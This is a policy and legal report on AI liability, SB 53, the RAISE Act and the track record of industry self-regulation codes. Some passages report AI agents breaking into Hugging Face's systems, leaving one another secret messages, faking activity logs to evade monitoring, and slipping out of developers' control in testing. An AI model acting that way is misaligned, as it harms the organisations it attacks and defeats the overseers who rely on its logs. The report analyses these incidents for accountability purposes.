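Suppose a voluntary code for AI home assistants recommends that the assistant ask for confirmation before it switches on a cooker. An assistant mistakes sound from the television for its owner's voice and turns on a hob, starting a fire that burns a resident.

The first developer followed the code. Its assistant asked for confirmation but mistook another line of television dialogue for "yes". In an American negligence case, following the code is good evidence that the developer took care. The resident would need to show that a reasonable company would have done more, perhaps by ignoring voices from loudspeakers. If that precaution was cheap and well known, the resident could win with the argument from *The T. J. Hooper*.

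A second developer never joined the code, and its product had no confirmation step. The resident can use the code to show what other companies thought necessary, and the developer can reply that it had a different safeguard. The resident must also prove that asking for confirmation would have prevented the fire. That may be difficult if sound from the television would probably have been taken as a reply.

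The third developer signed the code, put the code's logo on the box, and later removed the confirmation step because customers found it annoying. Breaking the code is again evidence of negligence but does not prove it. This developer is in a worse position than the second, however, because its records may show that it understood the danger and removed the safeguard anyway. A jury might award punitive damages on those facts. The logo could also support a separate claim that the developer misled customers.

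Under the EU Directive, the resident would probably win against all three. A hob that turns on because of a television programme is an obvious malfunction in ordinary use, so the court would presume a defect. Fire is a typical result of that defect, so the court would presume the causal link too. The first developer's compliance would not rebut either presumption. The third developer's logo might slightly strengthen the claim, because a product's presentation affects how safe people can expect it to be.

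### Should AI developers have a liability safe harbour?

Several American bills would give AI developers more protection than the general law does. A 2025 California bill, SB 813, would have made it easier for developers certified by approved private bodies to defend injury claims, but it stalled. A 2026 Illinois bill, SB 3444, proposed to shield developers of the most advanced models from liability for disasters, such as the death or serious injury of 100 people, if they had published safety reports and had not acted intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it.

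Supporters of a safe harbour have a good argument based on incentives. Companies have little reason to accept a demanding code if, as with GDPR codes, it earns them only uncertain credit. Liability can even discourage testing, because a developer that looks for dangerous behaviour and records what it finds creates evidence for future claimants. Protection for companies that test thoroughly would reduce that problem. It would also let them know in advance what they have to do, instead of finding out from a jury that already knows about the injury.

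The main objection to a complete safe harbour is that victims would bear the loss when a developer followed the code and its model still injured them. It would also remove the pressure that *The T. J. Hooper* put on tug owners to adopt cheap new radio receivers before their competitors did. That pressure is especially valuable in AI, where a code can fall behind the technology within months.

The content of the code also matters. Ohio's defence relies on frameworks that outside experts wrote and auditors know how to check. Under the GPAI Code, each developer chooses its own criteria for acceptable risk, so a safe harbour for complying with it would let a company write much of its own defence. The Illinois proposal had a similar weakness, since publishing a report is very little to require in exchange for protection against claims arising from a hundred deaths.

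More limited designs would keep some of the incentive. Legislators could protect compliant developers from punitive damages only, as Connecticut does for data breaches, so victims would still receive compensation. They could also pair protection with a compensation fund. Since 1988 the United States has paid people injured by certain vaccines from a tax on each dose, without requiring them to prove negligence, and in return has restricted lawsuits against manufacturers. A fund for AI would be harder to design because the number and size of claims are harder to estimate than they are for vaccines.

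EU countries have much less freedom to experiment. Article 15 of the Directive forbids national laws that limit or exclude a manufacturer's liability to an injured person, and the preamble specifically rules out financial caps. A government could still offer AI developers protection against claims outside the Directive.

Politicians in Brussels are arguing over whether to add liability rules. In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive, which would have made fault-based claims easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025. Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new rules in October 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants them to cover testing and development. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right, answered that the AI Act already provides a full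 rulebook. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), the Italian Socialist Brando Benifei discussed another difficulty, assigning responsibility among the many companies involved in an AI system.

Kokalari's answer leaves out compensation. The AI Act lets regulators fine a developer but gives an injured person no right to damages. The new product liability rules fill part of that gap, but only individuals can claim under them, so they would not have helped Hugging Face recover its own losses after OpenAI's models broke into its systems in July. Hugging Face would have to rely on national law, and in a negligence claim OpenAI could offer its compliance with the GPAI Code as evidence of care.

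## When does a statute make a developer follow its own safety policy?

A developer has a legal duty to follow its own safety policy if a statute requires it to publish one and penalises departures from it. California has had such a law since January 2026, and New York's takes effect in January 2027. Both laws list topics that the policy must address but don't specify how safe a model must be. They leave the policy's content to the company, so the company's own wording determines how strict the duty is.

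The Australian criminologist John Braithwaite proposed a version of this technique in 1982, which he called "enforced self-regulation". A company would write its own rules, a government agency would approve them, and the state would punish violations. The California and New York statutes leave out the approval step.

### What California's SB 53 requires

Senate Bill 53, whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to developers of "frontier models", those trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. The count includes later fine-tuning. The law does not cover models below the threshold, however capable they are. Most duties apply only to large frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

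A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework describing how it approaches ten topics:

- using national, international and industry standards;
- setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities and testing against them;
- applying safeguards based on the results;
- reviewing those results before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house;
- using outside evaluators;
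- updating the framework;
- protecting unreleased model weights from theft or tampering;
- responding to critical safety incidents;
- making sure that staff carry all this out;
- managing risks from internal use, including models that get around oversight.

The framework only has to cover catastrophic risk, which means a foreseeable risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model that helps with weapons of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control. Even for these risks, the developer only has to describe its approach. For example, it must explain how it uses outside evaluators, but no clause requires it to give them a minimum amount of time or access.

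The developer must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. With each new frontier model, it must publish a report summarising its risk assessments and their results, the role of outside evaluators and the other steps it took under the framework. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from internal use.

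SB 53 separately bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Large developers also may not make such statements about whether they follow their frameworks. Unlike the FTC, the state does not have to show that a statement was likely to affect what consumers do. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt.

Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition of such an incident is narrow. If thieves copied the weights of a frontier model, the developer would have to report the theft only if it led to death, injury or a catastrophe. Late amendments limited some categories to incidents that result in harm, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The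 amendments also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation.

Only the state's Attorney General can sue for that penalty, which applies when a developer violates its own framework, makes a false statement, or fails to provide a required document or incident report. For a developer with $40 billion in revenue, $1 million is 0.0025% of a year's sales, while the EU's maximum fine would be about $1.2 billion. An injured person cannot sue under SB 53 but could cite a framework violation in a negligence claim, because the statute leaves other remedies intact. Employees who manage these risks can sue if the company retaliates against them for reporting a violation. Legislators removed contractors from that protection.

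SB 53 lets a developer meet its incident-reporting rules by following a federal equivalent. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are at least as strict as California's. A developer that opts in complies with California's reporting rules if it meets the federal standards and violates SB 53 if it doesn't. A federal guidance document that isn't otherwise binding could therefore bind a company that chose it. The developer would still have to publish and follow its framework, because the option covers only incident reporting.

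### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature first passed a stricter version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, which would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the bill in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026.

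The amended Act requires the same frameworks and transparency reports as California's, as the law firm Morrison Foerster notes in its comparison. The main differences concern reporting and enforcement:

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
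| Enforcement | Attorney General | Attorney General and the new office |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

New York's office may be the most important difference, because the Department of Financial Services has broad power to make rules, while California's officials have very little. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General update the definition of a large developer, according to another California State Assembly analysis, but under the final text the Department of Technology only recommends changes. New York could therefore tighten some requirements without a new statute, though it is unclear how far its rules could dictate what developers promise in their frameworks.

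Illinois has also enacted a law on safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

### Can the federal government override these laws?

Congress can override both laws but had not done so by early December 2026. On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that hinder a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the agencies would need a court to rule that federal law already displaces it.

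Two drafts in Congress would override state AI laws. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published one in June 2026 that would suspend the laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. By September, Senate negotiators were working on another that would also impose a duty of care on developers and let the federal government block unsafe models, as Stan reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

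These drafts would have very different effects on safety policies. If Congress suspended SB 53 without a comparable replacement, a framework would go back to being a public promise, which the FTC or investors could enforce only under the ordinary rules on deception. Under the Senate draft, developers could face a stricter test than their own frameworks. The November midterm elections did not settle the matter. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to survive but thinks a federal standard is possible.

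### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public allegation under SB 53 came about five weeks after the law took effect. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February 2026. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it was the first model to reach the "high" risk category for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without the safeguards the framework required for this category, which were meant to stop models from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities.

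OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It had said so in the safety report released with the model. It did not believe GPT-5.3-Codex had that ability. The company also acknowledged that the framework's wording was "ambiguous", according to Nolan (2026) in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*.

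The critics disputed both steps of this argument. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. The Midas Project added that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier and weaker model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks alone. OpenAI itself had said it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests and its experts' judgment.

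SB 53 gives a court little help with such a dispute, because no official approved the framework and nobody recorded what its words were supposed to mean. The Attorney General could argue that a company should not benefit from its own unclear drafting, as judges often hold in contract cases. OpenAI could answer that courts are reluctant to impose penalties for breaking an unclear rule. If the safety report changed the framework, OpenAI also had to publish a modified version with a justification. If the report only clarified the framework, the original wording has to support OpenAI's reading.

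The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and it has not publicly brought a case over the release. OpenAI says it complied. The dispute would probably not have arisen if the framework had required the safeguards only for models with both high cyber risk and long-range autonomy. OpenAI was free to write it that way, and SB 53 would then have required the company to keep only that narrower promise.

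### Why California sued OpenAI under other laws

SB 53 proved less useful than its supporters had hoped after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. The incident killed and injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage. The law's nearest category was a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that the research non-profit METR had found that OpenAI's agents left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. But the deception must also show a materially higher catastrophic risk, and it does not count if it happened in a test designed to provoke deception. OpenAI was testing hacking skills, so lawyers could argue about both conditions.

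State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier and stricter bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident. The governor vetoed that bill in 2024. In August, OpenAI urged California to rely on federal and EU frameworks (OpenAI, 2025), but a year later it asked the state to strengthen SB 53, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026).

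California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, but not SB 53. The complaint alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested models under strict control while it "failed to comply with its own internal policies". SB 53 makes only a developer's published framework binding, and an internal policy may not be part of it. The Unfair Competition Law also covers "unlawful" practices, so the state could still use a breach of SB 53 to support its case.

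The older laws offer remedies that SB 53 lacks. Bonta wants court orders that would force OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. The penalty under the older laws is only $2,500 per violation for each defendant, so it would take 400 violations to reach SB 53's maximum for a single violation. But a court may count many violations if a company misled many people.

The investigation also showed how little SB 53 had required OpenAI to tell the state. OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). If those incidents injured nobody and did not meet the test for deception, OpenAI had no duty to report them. The state also accuses OpenAI of answering its subpoenas with blog posts and redacted messages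 (Johnson, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, 2026). OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singles the company out for a problem every major developer has identified, and that the company has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

### Does a binding policy become a weaker one?

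SB 53 gives companies the same reason to prefer vague wording as consumer law does. Suppose one developer promises in its framework that an outside laboratory will test every new model for 30 days, and another promises "appropriate" outside testing. If both then give the laboratory ten days, only the first has clearly broken the law, and SB 53 lets that developer change its wording to "appropriate" afterwards. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, summed up the statute's demands as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

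The duty also makes the promises that remain more reliable. A company can no longer quietly ignore its framework when a deadline approaches, and staff who notice a breach can report it with legal protection. Within days of a release, OpenAI had to publicly defend its reading of a single phrase, which would have been easier to avoid when the framework was only a company policy. A developer may also be more willing to spend a month on testing if a rival that made the same promise would face a penalty for skipping it.

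It is hard to tell which effect is larger, because developers have revised their policies since SB 53 passed, but for several reasons. The small penalty probably weakens both effects, since a company that barely notices a $1 million fine has little reason to keep a burdensome promise or to delete it. Bad publicity and demands for internal documents are likely to worry such a company more.

Some parts of SB 53 limit how far a company can weaken its framework. The framework must cover all ten topics, so a developer with no plan for internal use would have to admit that in writing. The published justification for a change lets journalists, employees and rivals compare the old and new versions. The justification must also be honest, so a developer that blamed new research for a looser threshold, when the real reason was a release date, could face a penalty for a misleading statement. The GPAI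 Code also requires its signatories' frameworks to be state-of-the-art.

However, no official has to find the justification convincing. "Our competitors do less" would be enough if it were true. The 30-day deadline runs from the change, so a developer could loosen a threshold on Monday, release a model on Tuesday and publish the new framework weeks later. It is unclear whether the Tuesday release would break the old framework. A developer can also write exceptions into its framework in advance, such as a right to relax a safeguard once a rival has released a similar model without one. Using such an exception would count as following the framework.

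### What if a regulator judged the policy?

A regulator with power over a safety policy's content could reject a weak threshold or an overly broad exception. Britain uses this method for offshore oil and gas. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988, the government began requiring each operator to write a safety case, a document that identifies the major hazards and explains how the operator controls them. The operator cannot start work until the regulator accepts the document, and must then follow it. An operator that wanted to weaken an important safeguard would need the regulator's agreement first.

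This protects much better against dilution, but it requires officials who understand the technology as well as the companies do. In its 2025 letter, OpenAI argued that states cannot carry out the most advanced safety reviews, which may require secret information and national security expertise. OpenAI had an obvious interest in avoiding state regulation, but few state agencies could hire enough people to judge whether a model is likely to help someone build a weapon. Approval can also make a regulator reluctant to criticise the policy after an accident, as it can with GDPR codes. If officials are slow, developers have to delay models that may be safe.

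An independent audit would be cheaper, because the auditor only has to check whether the company did what its framework promised. The summer 2025 draft of SB 53 would have required such audits every year from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement before the final vote. Audits would have given the Attorney General an outside opinion on whether OpenAI kept the promise it had made about GPT-5.3-Codex, though they would not have stopped OpenAI from writing a narrower one.

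## What did earlier voluntary codes achieve?

Most earlier voluntary codes that researchers have studied changed companies' behaviour slightly or not at all. The best-known exception is the American nuclear power industry, where a private institute inspects every plant and a government regulator can close any of them. Industries often report large improvements after adopting a code, but it is much harder to show that the code caused them.

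### Why members and non-members are hard to compare

Comparing companies that joined a code with companies that did not can give a misleading picture of its effect, because companies choose whether to join. The code will look more effective than it is if it attracts firms that have already ordered cleaner equipment and want the publicity, and less effective than it is if it attracts firms that want help with a pollution problem.

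Studies disagree about how much the US Environmental Protection Agency's voluntary 33/50 programme reduced pollution. In 1990 the agency asked companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals by 33% by 1992 and by 50% by 1995, compared with 1988. It ended the programme in 1996 and announced that releases had halved. *Motivating Without Mandates* (Coglianese and Nash, 2016), a review of research on voluntary environmental programmes, describes later studies of the results. One found that the programme cut toxic releases by about 28% in its first three years. Another found that firms had made most of the reductions before the programme began. A third found that the benefit in the chemical industry disappeared when the researcher left out two ozone-depleting chemicals, which binding rules already required companies to phase out.

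A good study therefore has to estimate what members would have done without the code. This is especially hard when the whole industry joins, as the carmakers and nuclear operators did, because there are no companies outside the code to compare them with.

### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American public blamed the chemical industry as a whole, and the share of people with a favourable opinion of it fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The industry's main trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, launched Responsible Care in 1989 and made it a condition of membership.

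The programme contained more than 100 management practices, on matters such as preventing pollution, preparing for emergencies and protecting workers, but it did not specify how much pollution a company had to cut. King and Lenox pointed out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that a member could meet the requirement to keep reducing waste by using less office paper. Members assessed their own progress every year and reported it to the association, which had never expelled anyone for falling short.

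In a study published in 2000, King and Lenox examined 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They used the toxic releases that plants must report to the government, giving more weight to the more poisonous chemicals. To tell whether a plant was dirty for its type, they estimated how much a plant of its size and product would normally emit. Members were larger, better known and dirtier than other firms.

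Members also improved more slowly than non-members. The difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each firm with itself over time, which removes the effect of permanent differences between firms. Few firms joined or left during the period, so this second test relied on few changes in membership. The study is therefore better evidence that Responsible Care did not speed up improvement than that it slowed it down. The industry as a whole improved faster after 1990, but members improved no faster than they had before.

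Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, dealt more directly with the problem that firms choose whether to join. They studied 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001 and used instrumental variables, factors that make a firm more likely to join but should not otherwise affect the pollution being measured. For example, local political pressure on a Dow Chemical plant in New Jersey might persuade the company to join Responsible Care, which would also bring Dow's Louisiana plant into the programme for reasons unrelated to that plant's emissions.

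Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution in the whole sample was falling by about 4% a year, so this was equivalent to losing roughly four years of progress. The size of the effect is less certain than the lack of improvement. An earlier draft of the study, with a somewhat smaller sample, also found no reduction on average, but it found an increase in pollution intensity, of 7–9%, in only some versions of the analysis. Membership may have increased pollution by reassuring the public and officials, so that members felt less pressure to spend money on cleaner equipment.

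The same researchers reached a much more favourable conclusion about accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants, a fall of 69%. Matching members with similar non-members lowered the estimate to 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Even that smaller reduction would have saved $180 million a year.

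One programme could increase pollution and reduce accidents because companies had good reason to adopt advice on preventing accidents even if nobody checked whether they did. An explosion destroys the company's own plant and injures its own staff, while routine emissions mostly harm the neighbours.

### Did outside certification help?

From 2005, the American Chemistry Council required members to have independent auditors certify their management systems, adding the outside checks that its critics had said were missing. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King claims that his research with Lenox directly helped the programme achieve its promise, and he lists third-party checks among the features of successful schemes.

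*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that certification had no statistically discernible effect on emissions. It compared the change at members' plants after certification began with the change at other chemical plants. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) used a similar method on 1,136 plants and found no significant effect on the number or severity of accidents. Serious accidents are rare, so the accident study could have missed a modest benefit.

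A likely reason is that the auditors certify a company's system for setting environmental goals and tracking progress, and a company with an excellent system can still set unambitious goals. Laws had also come to require much of what Responsible Care did, which left members less to do beyond compliance.

The industry still presents the programme as a success. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Safety By The Numbers* (2026) reports more than 2,000 outside audits since 2004 and a 24% fall in the most serious category of process safety events since 2017. These are real measures of safety, but the document compares members only with their own past performance. Better equipment or stricter laws could have produced the same fall at companies that never joined.

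### The European carmakers' promise on CO2

In 1998 the European carmakers' association, ACEA, promised to reduce the average CO2 emissions of its members' new cars to 140 grams per kilometre by 2008. The Japanese and Korean associations made the same promise for 2009. According to the news site EUbusiness, the average new car emitted 186 grams in 1995. The European Commission accepted the promises instead of proposing a law, but warned that it would consider legislation if the industry missed its targets.

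This promise was far more precise than anything in Responsible Care. It had a numerical target, a deadline and an official test, and the European Commission published the results every year. Reaching 140 grams on time required cuts of about 2.2% a year from 1995. By 2004 the average was about 163 grams, so the industry needed cuts of almost 4% a year for the remaining four years. The Commission called the growing gap "a cause of concern" in its monitoring report.

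In 2008 the average new car in the EU emitted about 154 grams of CO2 per kilometre, so the industry had delivered roughly 70% of the promised cut. The European Commission (2010) concluded that the objectives of the strategy behind the promises had been "only partly achieved". The promise may not have caused all of the reduction, because over the same period European drivers switched in large numbers to diesel cars, which emit less CO2 and which many governments taxed lightly. Nobody knows how far emissions would have fallen without the promise.

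The main weakness was that the target applied to the associations rather than to individual companies. A maker of heavy, powerful cars could therefore leave the cuts to makers of small ones, and no one had to pay a penalty if the average was too high.

The Commission announced in February 2007 that it would propose legislation, and the EU adopted it in April 2009. According to the European Parliament's *Emission performance standards for new passenger cars* (2009), the law aimed to limit the average for new cars to 130 grams. It gave each manufacturer its own limit, based on the weight of its cars, and phased the limits in until 2015. A manufacturer over its limit had to pay for every car it registered: €5 for the first gram, €15 for the second, €25 for the third and €95 for each further gram. A company that sold a million cars and missed its limit by five grams would have owed €235 million.

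Official emissions fell by about 1.3% a year between 1995 and 2007, and by about 3.5% a year between 2007 and 2015. The industry as a whole reached 130 grams two years early. Some of the faster fall had other causes, including the 2008 recession, high fuel prices and new car taxes. Much of it also appeared only in laboratory tests. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, estimated that emissions on the road exceeded official test results by less than 10% in 2001, but by around 40% by 2015. Heavy penalties gave manufacturers a strong reason to do well in the test, which they could do partly by exploiting its rules.

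### The UK code for connected devices

In 2016 attackers took over hundreds of thousands of internet-connected cameras and routers, largely by trying the manufacturers' default passwords. In October 2018 the British government published a voluntary code with 13 guidelines for makers of connected consumer products. The first three were to stop using default passwords, to give people a way to report security flaws, and to keep software updated. Officials had already warned that they would make the guidelines compulsory if the industry did not act.

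The second guideline is a useful test because it is cheap to follow and easy for outsiders to check. A company needs little more than a web page with a contact address, an explanation of what will happen to a report, and someone to read the messages. The IoT Security Foundation, an industry body, commissioned yearly surveys of whether manufacturers had a policy for handling reports. In 2018, just under 10% of the 331 companies surveyed had one. The share rose to 13% in 2019 and about 19% in 2020, but was still only about a quarter in 2023.

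The surveys covered companies around the world, including some that may never have read a British code. They also had no comparison group, and some of the slow rise would probably have happened without the code. Even if the code caused the entire increase, about three quarters of manufacturers still did not accept reports of security flaws after five years, although this was one of the code's cheapest steps. Shoppers cannot easily tell whether a camera's manufacturer accepts such reports, so companies that did gained few customers by it.

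Parliament passed the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act in 2022, and its duties took effect on 29 April 2024. They apply to anyone who makes connected consumer products for the British market. The Act's regulations ban universal default passwords and require a way to report flaws. They are weaker than the code on updates, because a manufacturer only has to state the minimum period it will provide them. The regulator can impose a fine of up to £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. In 2024 the share of surveyed manufacturers with a policy for reporting flaws rose to just over a third.

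The voluntary code had little direct effect on manufacturers, but it influenced later regulation. It became the basis for a European technical standard, and a company that follows the relevant parts of that standard counts as complying with the British requirements. The code also gave legislators tested wording and a list of measures that companies could not dismiss as impractical.

### The nuclear operators' institute

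American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. They feared that another serious accident at any plant could lead the public to demand that every plant close. Every company that operates a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to the institute.

INPO's main tool is peer inspection. About every two years, a team of INPO staff and experienced people from other operators spends roughly two weeks at each plant, watching crews work and checking equipment and records. The team rates the plant from 1, the best, to 5. INPO does not publish the ratings, but it shows them to the chief executives of all the operators at a yearly meeting. An executive whose plant has a poor rating has to explain it to people whose own businesses depend on that plant's safety.

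Operators also pay more to insure plants with poor INPO ratings. The insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, is a mutual company owned by the operators. It covers damage to their plants and requires them to belong to INPO.

If an operator still does not improve, INPO can turn to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors. King and Lenox report that by the time of their study INPO had twice chosen to share its assessment with the agency, which ordered a shutdown in one case. The most discussed case is Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, which the NRC shut down in 1987 after learning that control room staff had slept on duty. INPO had criticised the plant for years without much result. After the shutdown, INPO told the owner's directors that the recovery plan was inadequate, and the company's two most senior executives left within months.

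The industry's performance improved greatly. In 1980 the average reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year, and by the 2000s it had fewer than one. Reactors produced less than 60% of their potential output in 1980 and about 90% two decades later. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, since its inspections addressed the everyday mistakes that cause unplanned shutdowns. But every operator had joined, so researchers can't compare members with non-members. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and competition in electricity markets later gave owners another reason to keep their reactors running.

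Peer inspection can also fail. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten almost all the way through the steel lid of the reactor vessel. The corrosion had taken years, and neither INPO nor the NRC had noticed it.

### Do companies regulate themselves to avoid legislation?

Economists have a well-developed theory of why companies would limit themselves when no law requires it. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 1998) models this as a game in which companies first decide how much pollution to cut voluntarily. Consumers see the result and decide whether to organise and lobby for a law. If the companies have cut enough, a campaign is no longer worth its cost to consumers.

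In a simplified example, a law would cut pollution by 100 tonnes, people value each tonne cut at $1, and campaigning for the law would cost them $30. If companies voluntarily cut 75 tonnes, the law would add only $25 of benefit, less than the cost of the campaign, so nobody campaigns. Companies avoid having to cut the last 25 tonnes, and people get $75 of benefit instead of the $70 they would have had after paying for the campaign.

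Companies act voluntarily only when the threat of a law is moderate. If a campaign would cost $150, people won't start one, so companies have no reason to act. If it would cost only $2, companies would have to cut at least 98 tonnes to prevent it, and might as well wait for the law.

Maxwell and colleagues tested the theory on the 17 chemicals in the 33/50 programme, whose releases fell by 40% between 1987 and 1992. Releases were lower in states where more people belonged to conservation groups, which the researchers treated as a sign of a stronger threat of regulation. They argued that regulation could not explain the fall because the chemicals were unregulated at the time. That claim is too strong, because two of the chemicals were already due to come under binding rules on ozone-depleting substances. Coglianese and Nash add that the Environmental Protection Agency had announced plans to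 regulate most of the 17. These plans made the threat of law unusually credible, so the case still supports the theory.

The theory's conclusion that people are better off when companies forestall a law depends on the assumption that voluntary cuts are binding. A company will probably keep a cleaner factory once it has built one, but it can abandon a published promise after the campaign ends, and campaigners would then have to organise again.

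*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) reports experiments on how voters, environmental activists and government officials responded to voluntary programmes. Relatively modest programmes made all three groups less likely to seek stricter regulation, especially when every company in the industry took part. An industry may therefore be able to prevent a law by adopting a code that achieves much less than the law would have.

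### What reviews of voluntary programmes find

Reviews generally find small effects. Coglianese and Nash concluded that voluntary environmental programmes are at best a modest supplement to regulation, and that they work best when backed by strong community pressure and a threat of law. One of the more careful studies they discuss found that plants certified by outside auditors under ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, spent on average only one week less out of compliance with the law than other plants.

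Few companies join most programmes, which limits the total effect even if each member improves. The Environmental Protection Agency's flagship programme, Performance Track, had about 575 members at its peak, out of hundreds of thousands of eligible sites. Coglianese and Nash explain that governments attach strict entry conditions to the programmes with the best rewards, and these conditions deter companies from joining.

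Other reviews also raise doubts. The OECD's *Voluntary Approaches for Environmental Policy* calls the environmental effectiveness of such approaches "often questionable". The Ecologist's *Voluntary schemes cannot replace environmental regulation* describes a review in which more than three quarters of environmental schemes performed poorly.

But averages can hide differences in design. In *When Are Voluntary Environmental Programs More Effective?*, Flankova, Tashman and colleagues (2024) combined 103 studies of 23 programmes and found that those with more rigorous internal rules did more to improve their members' environmental and financial performance. This is the best general evidence that design matters, but it does not remove the selection problem, because a demanding programme may also attract companies that were already more serious.

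Inaraja Vera (2025) offers the main counterargument in *Voluntary Regulation*. A programme whose effect is hard to measure may still have one, and a voluntary programme may be the only option if legislators will not pass a law or officials cannot enforce one. Inaraja Vera also argues that the threat of a law does not always help, because it can make people less willing to enrol in an existing programme. These are fair points, but the article's main examples include programmes that pay farmers to protect land. Companies would need a different incentive to join a code that requires them to spend their own money.

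### Comparing the four cases

| | Responsible Care before 2005 | Carmakers' promise | UK device code | INPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable target | No, members set their own | Yes, for the industry average | For some guidelines | Yes, a rating for each plant |
| Outside checks | None required | Official tests and yearly public reports | Independent surveys only | Peer inspection about every two years |
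| Sanctions | Expulsion, never used | None | None | Higher premiums, pressure from peers, referral to the regulator |
| Threat of law | General | Explicit, but distant until 2007 | Explicit from the start | Regulator could already close a plant |
| Result | No fall in pollution due to the code; probably fewer accidents | About 70% of the promised cut | About a quarter of makers had a reporting policy after five years | Large improvement, cause uncertain |

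The carmakers did not keep their promise, but their target was measurable, so the Commission could show that they were behind schedule and knew what number to put in the law. Doing the same for Responsible Care would have taken years of statistical work. Poor reporting made the EU's disinformation code hard to assess too, and the American Safe Harbour for privacy accumulated hundreds of false membership claims before its regulator brought its first case.

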